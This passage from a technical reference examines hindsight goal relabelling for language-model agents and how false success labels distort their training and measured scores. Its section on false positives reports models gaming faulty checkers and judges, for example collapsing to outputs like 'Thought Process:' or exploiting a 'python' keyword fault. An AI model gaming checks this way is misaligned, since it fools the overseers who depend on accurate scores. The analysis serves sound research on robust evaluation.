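where $n$ is the number of relevant actions, $T$ is the total number of actions, and $\alpha$ is 0.8. The fraction $n/T$ favours attempts with little wasted effort, and the extra $n$ favours goals that take more steps. An example's chance of being in a training batch is proportional to its weight.

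The relabeller writes the goal first and then selects the actions relevant to it, so a false goal can change $n$. Suppose an attempt has ten steps. In four of them, the agent finds a mug, picks it up, goes to a cabinet and puts the mug inside. In another four, it goes to a microwave, opens it, looks inside and closes it, but never heats the mug. The other two steps are unrelated.

| Label | Relevant actions | Weight |
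|---|---|---|
| "Put a mug in the cabinet" (true) | 4 of 10 | 0.4^0.8 × 4 ≈ 1.9 |
| "Put a hot mug in the cabinet" (false) | 8 of 10 | 0.8^0.8 × 8 ≈ 6.7 |

The false label has about 3.5 times the weight of the true one, because it makes the visit to the microwave look useful. If the 99 other examples in the buffer each had a weight of 1.9, the false label would raise the attempt's share of the samples from 1% to about 3.4%. These figures were calculated for this reference. HSL may therefore sample generous labels more often, but this is an inference that nobody has tested.

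The effect may be limited, because a generous label doesn't always make more actions relevant. For the cup on the cold stove, filling the cup and carrying it to the stove are relevant to both "heat a cup of water" and the accurate "fill the cup and put it on the stove", so the weights would be about the same. The cooled tomato's weight may even have been very low, at about 0.45 if only the three printed steps out of 32 were relevant.

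A developer could test this by checking a sample of labels by hand and comparing the average weights of the true and false labels. Sampling every example equally would remove the effect, but it would lower performance by up to three percentage points in familiar rooms and by four to eight in unfamiliar ones.

### Preferring the new goal to the old one

Preference training trains a model to favour one of two options. The usual method for language models, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares two answers to the same prompt. In AgentHER, Ding instead pairs one attempt with two prompts. The attempt is preferred when paired with its hindsight goal $\hat g$ and rejected when paired with the original goal $g$.

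Let $r(g)$ be the change since the start of training in the log-probability that the model gives to the attempt when its goal is $g$. The loss for one pair is then

$$\ell = -w \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(\hat g) - r(g)\,]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The severity weight $w$ from AgentHER's failure detector makes attempts with worse mistakes count for less.

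When both labels are right, the comparison can show the agent exactly what it missed. In Ding's restaurant example, the new request leaves out the Michelin star, so the agent could learn that it missed the star. But the agent could also learn that finding one restaurant with a good rating is enough to satisfy "best-rated".

Each pair also depends on the judgement that the original attempt failed. If a scoring script wrongly rejected a success, training on the pair makes the model less likely to produce a correct attempt for the same request. Fine-tuning on the new goal alone doesn't have this problem.

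The loss depends only on the difference between $r(\hat g)$ and $r(g)$. Training can therefore reduce the loss by making the attempt much less likely for the old goal, without making it more likely for the new one. The standard derivation of DPO also contains a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when both options have the same prompt, but it doesn't cancel here because the prompts differ (an observation made for this reference). The loss may still be useful for training, but the standard argument for DPO doesn't justify it.

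On the 200 held-out web tasks, Qwen2.5-7B completed 24.0% after fine-tuning on the relabelled attempts, and 26.5% when Ding also used preference pairs. So most of AgentHER's gain came from fine-tuning. The extra 2.5 points are five tasks, for one model on one benchmark. The preference stage also adds a round of training, and Ding doesn't compare it with an equally long round of ordinary fine-tuning.

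Li and colleagues first fine-tune the agent with HSL, then train it to prefer the benchmark's demonstrations to its own failed attempts. The preference training uses no hindsight goals, so a false label can't affect its comparisons. Over three runs, it raised the average WebShop score from 66.5 to 70.3, but success in unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms was about a point lower.

### Remembering what the agent could have done

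A program can also save what it learned as text for the agent to read before later tasks, leaving the model unchanged. *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called ECHO, which uses GPT-4o throughout. In the paper's grid world, where every task is to pick up an object, ECHO works as follows.

1. The model summarises the attempt and lists every object the agent discovered.
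2. It names all the goals that an agent "could pursue" there.
3. For each goal, it writes a short plan based on the summary.
4. If the memory already contains a plan for that goal, the program keeps the shorter one.

In one example, the agent failed to pick up a grey key but saw a grey star on the way. ECHO saved a plan to go north from the start, move towards the star in the north-east, and pick it up. The agent had never carried out this plan, so ECHO rewrote the actions as well as the goal.

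This carries a risk that ordinary relabelling doesn't. One can check whether an agent picked up a star by looking for the observation that confirms it. But the record doesn't show whether the agent could have picked up the star, because that partly depends on what would have happened next. A locked door might have been in the way, for instance. The model has to fill the gap with general knowledge, and so would a second model reading the same record.

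Hu and colleagues gave 40 of these plans to the agent, which reached the goal 34 times. In four of the six failures the agent didn't follow the plan, and in the other two the plan contained an impossible step. Those two plans are 5% of the sample, but the true rate of plans with an impossible step could plausibly be from 1% to 17% (a 95% confidence interval calculated for this reference). The test also doesn't show how often the agent would have reached the same goals without a plan. And it takes less guesswork to claim that the agent could have picked up an object it had already seen than to claim that it "could have heated the water".

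Keeping the shorter plan, as LMA3 does with its action sequences, can make an error permanent. If the memory contains "go to the star and pick it up", a longer plan that correctly includes a detour will never replace it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this risk but consider it very rare, because the model can decline to suggest a goal. But in their printed prompts for the grid world, they ask the model for every possible goal and never tell it that it can decline.

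The grid world consisted of ten environments with 16 tasks each. ECHO's average reward there was 80% higher than that of an agent without a memory and 42% higher than that of the next best method. In a second benchmark, the agent answers 248 questions by contacting simulated colleagues. ECHO beat the agent without a memory on this benchmark and needed about 1.6 fewer messages per question, but it was 4.6% less accurate than Reflexion, which saves only general advice to itself.

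In that second benchmark, ECHO saves a final answer along with each plan. The prompt tells the model to leave both blank if either is unclear. But if the model is confidently wrong, the memory will contain a false answer that the agent may rely on for related questions.

Ding compared AgentHER with a version of ECHO adapted for fine-tuning. The agent trained with adapted ECHO completed 21.6% of the web tasks, about five percentage points fewer than with AgentHER but more than an agent trained only on successes. Ding suggests that rewriting trajectories can amplify errors in reasoning. This is weak evidence against rewriting, because Ding built the adapted version himself, and Hu and colleagues designed ECHO as a memory.

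Before ECHO, *Hindsight Planner* (2024) also added actions to the record of an imperfect attempt, aiming to complete the task. For the cup on the cold stove, the program could append "turn on the stove" instead of describing the water as hot. This would be a better training example than the generous label, but nobody would know whether the stove works until an agent tried it.

A false entry in an agent's memory is easier to fix than false training data, since a developer can read the entry and delete it. But it can also do harm sooner, because a single false plan can mislead the agent the next time the agent reads it, whereas one false label is a small part of a large fine-tuning dataset.

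### Trying the new task before saving the lesson

Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, also save lessons as text, but they first have the agent attempt the relabelled task. A language model summarises a failed attempt and writes a new task that the agent's behaviour would have solved. A grader decides whether the agent succeeds at this new task, and another model turns the new attempt and its grade into advice for a knowledge base that the agent can search during later tasks.

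This is safer than saving an untested claim, because the advice comes from an attempt the agent made. If the new task overstates what happened the first time, the agent may fail it, and the grader can record the failure.

The table shows the effect of relabelling on three benchmarks: OSWorld (desktop tasks), τ²-Bench (customer service) and SpreadsheetBench. The names in brackets in the table are the models that Kirtania and colleagues paired with their desktop agent.

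| Benchmark | No knowledge base | Without relabelling | With relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (o3) | 53.3 | 56.8 | 61.7 |
| OSWorld (GPT-5.2) | 63.0 | 65.8 | 68.3 |
| τ²-Bench | 56.6 | 59.1 | 62.5 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 44.3 | 46.8 | 48.5 |

They also tried two simpler ways of building the knowledge base, and relabelling improved the scores in all 12 comparisons. However, the two simpler methods have identical scores in every OSWorld comparison, which is surprising for separate runs.

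A larger problem is that relabelling gives the system more experience. On OSWorld, the knowledge base starts from 20 attempts, and relabelling adds about ten more. A fairer comparison would give the version without relabelling ten extra attempts at ordinary tasks. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the relabelled tasks rather than from additional practice.

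The reported number of successes is also inconsistent. Kirtania and colleagues start with equal numbers of successful and failed attempts. They report that relabelling turns about half of the failures into successes and changes the mix from 50/50 to roughly 66/33. If there are ten of each and five of the new attempts succeed, there are three ways to count them (calculated for this reference):

| What happens to the new attempts | Successes | Failures | Mix |
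|---|---|---|---|
| Each new success replaces the original failure | 15 | 5 | 75/25 |
| The program adds only the new successes | 15 | 10 | 60/40 |
| The program adds all the new attempts | 15 | 15 | 50/50 |

None of these gives 66/33. The published algorithm adds every new attempt, so the mix wouldn't change. Adding every attempt would give 66/33 only if all ten new attempts succeeded. The discrepancy doesn't affect the benchmark scores, but it undermines the explanation that relabelling helps by shifting the knowledge base towards successes.

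BREW's protection against false labels also depends on the grader. OSWorld has scripts that check its own tasks, but a newly invented task needs either a new script or a judge that can assess it without one. A lenient judge would be especially harmful because, as Kirtania and colleagues explain, the grade determines what kind of advice the system writes. For example, if an attempt to heat water leaves the cup on a cold stove, a correct failing grade leads the system to record a warning that this doesn't work, but a passing grade leads it to record the attempt as a way to heat water.

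## How false labels change what a goal means to the agent

An agent learns what "heat a cup of water on the stove" means only from the trajectories labelled with that instruction. This *learned goal representation* affects what the agent does when given the instruction and, if it judges its own attempts, what it counts as success. If every trajectory shows water getting hot, the agent learns to heat water. If half of them end with a cup on a cold stove, it learns that either outcome counts. If nearly all of them do, it learns that the instruction means putting a cup on the stove.

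An agent that is bad at heating things can improve with practice if it knows what heating is, but if it has learned the wrong meaning, the same practice will make it better at the wrong thing.

### Rare goals collect the most false labels

The overall share of false labels can hide a much higher share for a particular goal. Let $b$ be how often the agent truly achieves the goal. The hit rate $h$ is the chance that the labelling system credits a real success, and the false-positive rate $f$ is the chance that it credits an attempt that fell short. The system then correctly labels a share $hb$ of all attempts as successes and wrongly labels a share $f(1-b)$ as successes. The false share of the goal's labels is

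$$q = \frac{f(1-b)}{f(1-b) + hb}$$

The table shows the labels that 1,000 attempts would produce, calculated for this reference. It uses the 91% hit rate and 9% false-positive rate that Colas and colleagues estimated for LMA3's judge.

| How often the agent achieves the goal | True labels | False labels | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 455 | 45 | 9% |
| 20% | 182 | 72 | 28% |
| 5% | 46 | 86 | 65% |
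| 1% | 9 | 89 | 91% |

The judge has the same error rates in every row. At these rates, most of a goal's labels are false when the agent achieves it in fewer than 9% of attempts. Hard goals therefore have the largest share of false labels, and they are also the goals for which developers most need extra training data.

The same formula can be written as a ratio of true labels to false ones:

$$\frac{1-q}{q} = \frac{h}{f} \times \frac{b}{1-b}$$

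At a success rate of 5%, there is one real success for every 19 failures. The judge multiplies that ratio by $h/f$, or about 10, which leaves roughly one true label for every two false ones. A second judge with the same error rates would multiply it by 10 again and reduce the share of false labels to 16%, but only if its errors were independent of the first judge's.

$h$ and $f$ probably differ between easy and hard goals and change as the agent improves, but the formula treats them as constant. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of language models trained with automatic checkers. One checker it describes wrongly rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If LMA3's hit rate fell to 51% for a goal that the agent achieves 5% of the time, the false share would rise from 65% to 77%. The same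 checker's false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the answers got stronger. These figures come from written answers, but Andrade and colleagues also found that judges were more lenient with stronger agents.

The table also assumes that the judge considers the goal after every attempt, so it is a better guide to judges that must rule on an assigned goal than to relabellers that choose what to mention. A relabeller writes its own list, so most attempts have little chance of receiving any particular label. For a relabeller, $f$ is the chance that it writes "heat a cup of water" after an attempt that heated none. This chance is close to zero when the agent spent the attempt slicing potatoes, and may be high when it left a cup on a cold stove. With an $f$ of 1% and the same hit rate, the false share would be 17% at a 5% success rate.

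### One short false success can displace the true ones

LMA3 keeps only the shortest success it finds for each goal. This rule favours false successes, because leaving out a necessary step makes a sequence of actions shorter.

Suppose an agent needs at least five actions to heat a cup of water, and the last one turns on the stove. If the judge accepts the first four actions as a success even once, LMA3 will store them. No true success can replace them, because every true success is longer. Colas and colleagues don't describe any step that removes a stored sequence when it later fails.

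With a 9% chance of a false success at each failed attempt, the chance of at least one in 20 attempts is

$$1 - 0.91^{20} \approx 0.85$$

or 85% (calculated for this reference). This assumes that the judge considers the goal each time, that its errors are independent, and that any false success is shorter than the true ones. The last condition often won't hold, since an agent may wander about before it falls short. The errors aren't fully independent either. LMA3's judge runs at temperature 0, so it will tend to give identical records identical verdicts, and repeating the same failed attempt adds little risk.

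An imitation learner trained on the same labels would be less vulnerable. If 9% of its examples were false, it would still train on correct behaviour in the other 91%. In LMA3, a single false example can determine everything the agent does for that goal.

Short false sequences may partly explain why LMA3's agents scored lower on the 69 test goals when they relied on their own labels. Colas and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the relabeller describing other achievements, but their published results don't separate the two possible causes.

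A developer could reduce the risk by requiring two independent checks before a shorter sequence replaces a longer one. If each check wrongly accepts 9% of failures, the chance of a false replacement within 20 attempts falls from 85% to about 15% (calculated for this reference). The developer could also keep the old sequence so that the program can go back to it.

### Errors spread to larger goals

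When LMA3's goal generator combines stored goals into a larger one, it treats them as skills the agent has mastered. To serve a roasted sliced potato with a fried diced apple, for example, the agent has to dice and fry the apple, then slice the potato and cook it in the oven.

If the stored sequence for slicing the potato ends just before the cut, the agent will roast a whole potato, even though its plan and its cooking are correct. The error comes from a label written perhaps thousands of episodes earlier.

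If each stored sequence has a 91% chance of doing what its name says, the chance that all four do is

$$0.91^4 \approx 0.69$$

If 91% of labels are true, as for a goal that the agent achieves half the time (first row of the table), almost a third of four-part plans would contain at least one false skill. For goals with 65% false labels, the chance that all four skills are right is only about 1.5%.

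Larger goals can become parts of later ones. A goal built from four such plans depends on 16 basic skills, and the chance that all 16 are right is 22%. These calculations, made for this reference, treat the errors as independent and assume that correct skills always work in combination. The second assumption favours LMA3, because the program records every sequence from the start of an episode, when the kitchen is in its original state. A sequence may therefore fail when it follows another that has already moved the potato.

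A false skill does not automatically produce a false label for the larger goal, because the judge evaluates the new attempt at that goal separately. If 31% of the combined attempts fail and the judge wrongly accepts 9% of those, only about 4% of the accepted attempts are failures. The agent still wastes a lot of practice on plans that can't work, but the judge stops most of the errors from spreading. This protection fails when the judge repeats its earlier mistake. If it accepted an unsliced potato as sliced the first time, it may well do so again, especially now that the record is longer and the potato is one detail among many.

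### Learning a judge from the labels

IMAGINE, the agent in *Language as a Cognitive Tool*, learns a reward function from its social partner's descriptions and makes up new goals by recombining the words of familiar ones. In an example from Colas and colleagues, such an agent that knows "cut the apple", "pick the apple" and "cut the parsley" could come up with "pick up the parsley".

In such a system, a false label adds a bad trajectory and also becomes an example of success for the reward function that scores later attempts. If the reward function learns that a cup on a cold stove counts as heated, it will keep rewarding that outcome after the relabeller stops making the mistake. It may also apply the mistake to "heat a cup of milk", a goal that nobody has described.

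A learned reward function can also make a labelling error more consistent, or remove it. Suppose the relabeller writes "heat a cup of water" for 60% of the attempts that end with a cup on a cold stove, and the agent treats the other 40% as failures. A reward function that gives the more likely verdict will accept all the attempts as successes. If the relabeller makes the mistake only 40% of the time, the same function will reject them all. IMAGINE's social partner was accurate, so its results can't show which would happen with a language model's descriptions.

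### True labels can mislead too

Some attempts succeed by luck. In a hypothetical text game, a chest contains a red key in 20% of episodes, and a distant shop always sells one. The agent opens the chest in 80 attempts and goes to the shop in 10. It gets 16 keys from the chest and 10 from the shop, so the relabeller correctly labels 26 attempts "get a red key".

But 16 of those 26 examples show the agent opening the chest. An agent that imitates them will open the chest about 62% of the time and get a key in only 51% of episodes, although going to the shop would always work. The failed visits to the chest are missing from these examples because the relabeller stored them under other goals, such as "open the chest".

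In general, the share of the examples for goal $g$ that show action $a$ is

$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{P(a)\,P(g \mid a)}{\sum_{a'} P(a')\,P(g \mid a')}$$

where $P(a)$ is how often the agent tried the action and $P(g \mid a)$ is how often the action led to the goal. A common action with a low success rate can therefore outnumber a rare one that always works. Li and colleagues define the "hindsight expert" in their theorem in much the same way, as the actions the agent took on its way to a goal that the relabeller says it reached. Lucky guesses make this expert worse than an ideal one even if the relabeller never makes a mistake.

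If the agent kept practising the same goal, it would gradually come to favour the shop, but it wouldn't if it trained only once on a fixed set of attempts. Storing the failed visits to the chest under "get a red key" would also help an agent that learns from rewards, because it could see that the chest usually doesn't contain one.

LMA3 avoids the problem because its kitchen starts the same in every episode and responds to actions the same way each time, so a sequence that worked once will work again. Colas and colleagues chose this setting partly to save money on calls to the language model, and they acknowledge that it limits how well the skills generalise. In a world with chance events, keeping the shortest sequence would be a poor rule because the shortest successful sequence is often the one that relied most on luck.

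A generous description makes luck look like skill. The label "Work out where the red key is" implies that the agent knew where to look, when it only opened a chest.

Easy goals can also crowd out hard ones even when every label is true, as "put" goals did in HSL's relabelled data. The agent trained with 800 demonstrations succeeded at every "put" task and at more than 80% of the cleaning, heating and cooling tasks. It did noticeably worse on "put two" than on "put", and succeeded at only 54.85% of tasks that involved examining an object under a lamp.

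Li and colleagues attribute these differences to the shortage of "put two" and examining goals in the relabelled data. That is plausible, but examining tasks are also rare in the original demonstrations (under 10%) and may be harder for the agent. HSL's sampling weights reduce the imbalance but can't create examples of a goal the agent never reaches.

False labels do more harm to goals whose examples have been crowded out. HSL's buffer of 100 relabelled examples usually contains fewer than five for the examining tasks. One false label among four is a quarter of the relabelled evidence for that goal, whereas one among 50 "put" examples would hardly matter. A generous relabeller may also write "put two mugs in the cabinet" when the agent has put in only one. If that happens often, the agent will learn to treat "put two" as the easier one-object task that already dominates the data.

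### Do false positives do more harm than false negatives?

False positives seem more harmful than false negatives, because a false positive encourages the agent to repeat a failure, while a false negative only hides a success, and the agent can usually learn from another one. Several experiments support this intuition, but comparing the two kinds of error fairly is harder than it seems.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, trained agents in three games with few natural rewards. The agents received extra rewards when a vision-language model rated their behaviour as matching an instruction. The model converted the two into lists of numbers and measured how similar the lists were. These rewards hurt performance in all three games. On average, agents with the two versions of these rewards scored 49% and 41% below agents rewarded for exploring new situations,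 while agents with neither kind of extra reward scored only 28% below those exploring agents.

Huang and colleagues took correctly matched pairs of instructions and behaviour and altered them so that the behaviour no longer satisfied the instruction. They reversed the behaviour, added "do not" to the instruction, swapped the order of two tasks, or cut one of them out. The reward model still gave the altered pairs high scores, so this kind of model might reward an agent for picking up a tool when the instruction was to pick it up and then fix a machine. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agents learned to repeat the easiest actions that earned a reward, such as moving in a particular direction. They also received rewards for falling off cliffs.

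The researchers then compared the two kinds of error directly by adding each to accurate rewards. One version removed the reward from a chosen percentage of the places where the agent should have received one. The other kept all of those rewards and added a small one-off reward in locations covering the same percentage of the map. The false rewards lowered the agent's final score more than the missing ones.

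However, the two versions didn't contain the same number of errors. A map has far more ordinary locations than places that deserve a reward, so errors at 10% of the map's locations far outnumber errors in 10% of the deserved rewards. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their games have unusually sparse rewards, which may exaggerate the harm from false positives, and that rewarding partial success can sometimes help an agent explore. Their reward models were older and simpler than a current language model that reads a text record, so the error rates don't apply to hindsight relabelling.

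In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) used goal relabelling to train an agent to move a robot arm's hand to a given point. They randomly changed some rewards from success to failure (false negatives) or from failure to success (false positives). The agent still learned the task with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance fell sharply as the rate of false positives rose.

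Here too, equal error rates can produce very different numbers of errors. If 50 of 1,000 steps deserve a reward, a false-negative rate of 10% removes five rewards, while a false-positive rate of 10% adds 95. With those 95 added, about two thirds of all rewards are false (calculated for this reference with an invented success rate). Relabelling raises the share of steps that deserve a reward, so the real imbalance was probably smaller. Still, some of the difference may have arisen because there were more false rewards, rather than because each did more harm. This hardly matters to a developer choosing a judge, because an agent that usually fails will meet the same imbalance in practice.

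Lin and colleagues responded with a reward function that eliminates false positives by counting a goal as reached only if the new camera image exactly matches the goal image. Two images are almost never identical, so without relabelling the agent would receive no rewards. The program therefore replaces the goal in 45% of the training samples with the image the robot has just seen, which guarantees a match. The method rejects many real successes, but it performed about as well as one with access to the true positions of objects. Exact matching has no obvious equivalent for sentences, although a label that stays close to the wording of the observations follows the same principle.

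Experiments with language models allow a fairer comparison of false positives and false negatives. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Rad and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write code and randomly changed the verdicts on its programs, while holding $h - f$, the hit rate minus the false-positive rate, at 0.3. False positives did slightly more harm. The model scored 14.6 when most of the errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 with accurate verdicts.

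False positives make a bigger difference when the model can produce them on purpose. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) tested this on arithmetic problems with a checker that had deliberate faults. The trained model solved 85.6% of the problems when the checker was accurate, but 0.6% when it also accepted any answer containing the word "python". When the faulty checker accepted answers that began with "Certainly", the model's accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%. Another fault worked only half the time, and the model did not learn to exploit it.

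False positives may do little damage if the model can't seek them out. In another study in the survey, weak tests accepted some incorrect programs and raised the model's training reward by about eight points, but its accuracy on new problems hardly changed. By contrast, a language-model judge described in the same survey tended to accept answers that started like an explanation. After training against this judge, 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

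Labelling a cup on a cold stove as heated is more like the "python" fault than like random noise. The agent can put a cup there at any time, and a relabeller that associates stoves with heating may give it credit for heating the cup almost every time. This is an analogy, since most of the studies in the survey concern mathematics, and Gupta and Joshi found none that trained an agent on long tasks with a faulty judge.

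Huang and colleagues' remedy addresses rewards that come too easily. The agent receives a single reward when the match with an instruction passes a strict threshold, minus an amount that grows with how often the model has recently detected that instruction:

$$r = \max(\text{match} - \text{frequency},\ 0)$$

Here "match" is 1 or 0, and "frequency" is the share of recent steps at which the model marked the instruction as fulfilled. Subtracting the frequency raised the average scores of the two versions by 67% and 22%, but lowered both versions' scores in one of the three games. The subtraction penalises frequent successes whether they are real or false. In hindsight relabelling, a similar rule would reduce the influence of a common correct label, such as "put a mug in the cabinet", as well as that of a false label the relabeller often repeats.

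### When true labels outvote false ones

The strongest reply to these worries is that an agent doesn't need perfect labels, because real successes receive credit more often than failures do. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show this with a simple formula. If $R$ is 1 for a real success and 0 for a failure, the average reward that a noisy judge gives is

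$$f + (h - f)\,R$$

With LMA3's rates, a real success earns an average reward of 0.91 and a failure earns 0.09. An agent that compares average rewards can learn from this difference even if the goal is so rare that 65% of its success labels are false. As long as $h$ is greater than $f$, the errors shrink the difference but don't reverse it. Cai and colleagues also show that, when both rates are known, subtracting $f$ from each reward and dividing by $h - f$ removes the distortion.

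An agent that only imitates accepted attempts doesn't see how often each behaviour failed, but it can still improve by repeated practice. Suppose it actually heats the water in 5% of attempts. The judge accepts some attempts, and the agent learns to copy them in the same proportions, then makes new attempts at the same goal. If 65% of the accepted attempts are false successes, the agent heats the water 35% of the time after one round. Each further round multiplies the ratio of successes to failures by about 10.

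This works only if the judge's errors are spread evenly across failures. In the right-hand column below, the judge still accepts about 9% of failures at the start, but its errors are concentrated in one kind of failure. One failure in ten leaves the cup on a cold stove, and the judge accepts 80% of those but only 1% of the others.

| Rounds of practice | Success rate with evenly spread errors | Success rate with concentrated errors |
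|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 84% | 40% |
| 3 | 98% | 44% |

After three rounds, almost all of the failures in the right-hand column are cups on a cold stove. If the judge accepted this mistake as often as real heating, the agent would never learn to prefer heating. If the judge accepted it more often, the mistake would eventually become the agent's usual behaviour. These figures were calculated for this reference and assume perfect imitation. They show why an average error rate measured before training can be misleading, as *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* also concludes. Cai and colleagues' formula is limited in the same way, because it assumes that error rates don't depend on what the agent did.

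For true labels to outweigh false ones, the learning method must also take into account how many there are of each. Reward learning does this by averaging over attempts, and imitation does it by reflecting the proportions in its data. LMA3's shortest-sequence rule ignores the counts, so one false success can displace 50 true ones if it has fewer steps.

Accurate labels from another source can help, but an agent may need a lot of them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, as Gupta and Joshi describe it, replacing the faulty checker with an accurate one at every tenth training step let models that had stopped improving recover slowly. Preventing a complete collapse required the accurate checker at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the answers that fooled the faulty one. HSL has a steady source of accurate examples in its demonstrations, which receive most of the weight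 in training. This may partly explain why it improved so much with about one false label in ten. AgentHER's tolerance of invalid labels is weaker evidence, since a good overall success rate can hide a few goals whose meaning has changed.

An autotelic agent is most vulnerable to false labels when it discovers a new goal. The relabeller's first label for "heat a cup of water" adds that goal to the agent's list, often before the agent has ever heated anything. If that label is false, the agent's only example of the goal is wrong, however accurate the labels are on average. Practice can correct what the goal means to the agent only if the agent later heats some water, perhaps by accident, and the training method gives that success enough weight. The first few labels for each new goal are therefore the most worth checking by hand or in a simulator.

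## Measuring what the agent can do

False labels distort an agent's score as well as its training. *Apparent competence*, the success rate according to the system's own labels or judge, can rise while the agent behaves as before. To find out what the agent can do, evaluators have to choose the goals before the attempt and check the results without relying on the model that wrote the labels.

### How a score rises without any gain in skill

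Choosing the goal after the attempt can raise a success rate without any improvement in the agent. An agent that fails to put a hot mug in a cabinet has nearly always opened or picked up something, and a relabeller can count that as a success. Only 14% of the web attempts that Ding collected for AgentHER succeeded. Counting the relabelled failures as successes would raise the share to 76% (calculated for this reference), although the agent and its attempts are the same. Ding avoids this mistake by measuring skill on held-out tasks. The extra successes that BREW gets by relabelling failures need the same caution as a measure of skill.

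A score can also rise because the same model labels the training trajectories and grades the test. If the model's false labels have taught the agent that putting a cup on a cold stove counts as heating it, the model will probably accept the same behaviour in a test. The score then rises as the agent gets better at putting cups on cold stoves.

Finally, an agent's repertoire looks larger if every new wording counts as a new goal. A relabeller with three verbs (put, place, store) and four names for the same cupboard can describe putting a potato there in 12 ways.

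### LMA3's 9,000 goals

LMA3 collected about 9,000 goal descriptions in a kitchen with only 143 possible commands. An agent can combine these commands in many ways, so most of the descriptions could in principle describe different goals, but Colas and colleagues don't report how many do.

Some are clearly rewordings. In one printed plan, the agent must "pick up" an apple and "take" a potato, then place one in the "cupboard" and the other in the "kitchen cabinet", which is presumably the same piece of furniture. LMA3 stores a separate action sequence for each wording, so the agent could have a correct sequence for "cupboard" and an incorrect one for "kitchen cabinet".

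A better count would group the descriptions by the game state that counts as success, such as the potato being in the cupboard. This is harder for vague goals like "waste food", because somebody would first have to decide what qualifies as waste.

Rewordings also affect how mastery is measured. Colas and colleagues tested each agent on 200 goals drawn at random from its own list, 200 that only this agent had discovered, and 200 that only other agents had discovered. An achievement with 12 wordings is 12 times as likely to enter such a sample as one with a single wording. They scored the agent's success using LMA3's reward function, the same call that checks labels during training.

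### Correcting the score for the judge's errors

Colas and colleagues also measured how often this judge is wrong. People labelled 100 trajectories, 56 as successes and 44 as failures. The judge got 9% of each group wrong, or about five successes and four failures. With so few cases, its actual false-positive rate could plausibly be from 2.5% to 21.7%, and its false-negative rate from 3% to 20% (95% confidence intervals calculated for this reference).

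If the 9% figures are right, they can be used to correct the score. Let $t$ be the agent's true success rate and $m$ the rate that the judge reports. The judge accepts 91% of the successes and 9% of the failures, so

$$m = 0.91\,t + 0.09\,(1-t) = 0.09 + 0.82\,t$$

and therefore

$$t = \frac{m - 0.09}{0.82}$$

| True success rate | Rate the judge reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% |
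| 90% | 83% |
| 100% | 91% |

The score is too high for a weak agent and too low for a strong one. An agent that never achieves anything still scores 9%.

This is a special case of a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. With hit rate $h$ and false-positive rate $f$, the formula is

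$$t = \frac{m - f}{h - f}$$

When the judge's two error rates differ, its score is accurate at a true rate other than 50%. In one example, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so its scores are too high whenever the true rate is below 75%.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates it uses. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those rates. If LMA3's judge reports success on 30% of 200 test goals, the corrected rate is 26%. With error rates estimated from only 100 labelled trajectories, the interval runs from about 12% to 36% (calculated for this reference). The 44 labelled failures contribute slightly more uncertainty than the 200 test goals do, so labelling more failures would narrow the interval more than testing more goals.

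Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten successes and ten failures first, then using the results to divide the remaining labels between the two. If the agent succeeds about a quarter of the time and the judge's two error rates are equal, failures should get roughly three times as many labels as successes.

The error rates also have to be measured on the agent under test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used one judge to mark two language models' answers to biology questions. The difference $h - f$ was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Fiedler found that applying the error rates measured on one model's answers to both models can make the better model appear clearly worse.

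Training can cause the same problem with a single agent. Suppose an agent's true success rate stays at 20%, but it learns to fail in ways that the judge accepts, and the judge's false-positive rate rises from 9% to 30%. The reported score rises from 25% to 42%. Correcting both scores with the original error rates gives 20% and 40%, so the agent appears to have doubled its success rate without improving (calculated for this reference with invented rates). Colas and colleagues don't report which stage of training their 100 labelled trajectories came from.

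### Errors that repeat

The correction assumes that the judge errs independently in 9% of cases, which LMA3's design makes doubtful. The following argument is this reference's own inference, and nobody has tested it.

When LMA3 attempts a goal on its list, it replays a stored sequence in an identical kitchen, so the game produces nearly the same text as before. The judge has already accepted that text once, and at temperature 0 it may well repeat a mistake.

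Suppose 40 of the 200 stored sequences in a test are false. A judge that made fresh mistakes would report a success rate of about 75%, and the correction would recover the true 80%. But if the judge repeats its earlier verdict every time, it will report 100%, whether 40 sequences are false or none are. The correction then gives 111%, which is impossible. Averaging many runs wouldn't help, because every run would contain the same 40 mistakes.

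The judge probably wouldn't give the same verdict every time. A replay may leave out later actions that were in the original record, and the prompt may list different goals, either of which could change the verdict. Still, the 9% rate came from a general sample of trajectories, whereas the judge has already accepted every false sequence on the agent's list once.

### What an exact test found

The 69-goal test doesn't have this problem, because a program checks the results. Most of its goals require applying one action to one object, but the hardest is to find the recipe in the cookbook, prepare the meal and eat it.

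After training, Colas and colleagues ran an *oracle search* through each agent's stored action sequences for ones that achieve the 69 goals. For the full system, the search found sequences for 98% of the goals on average, and the figure ranged from 96% to 99% across all four versions of LMA3. Colas and colleagues attribute the agents' lower scores without this search to achievements that the relabeller left out.

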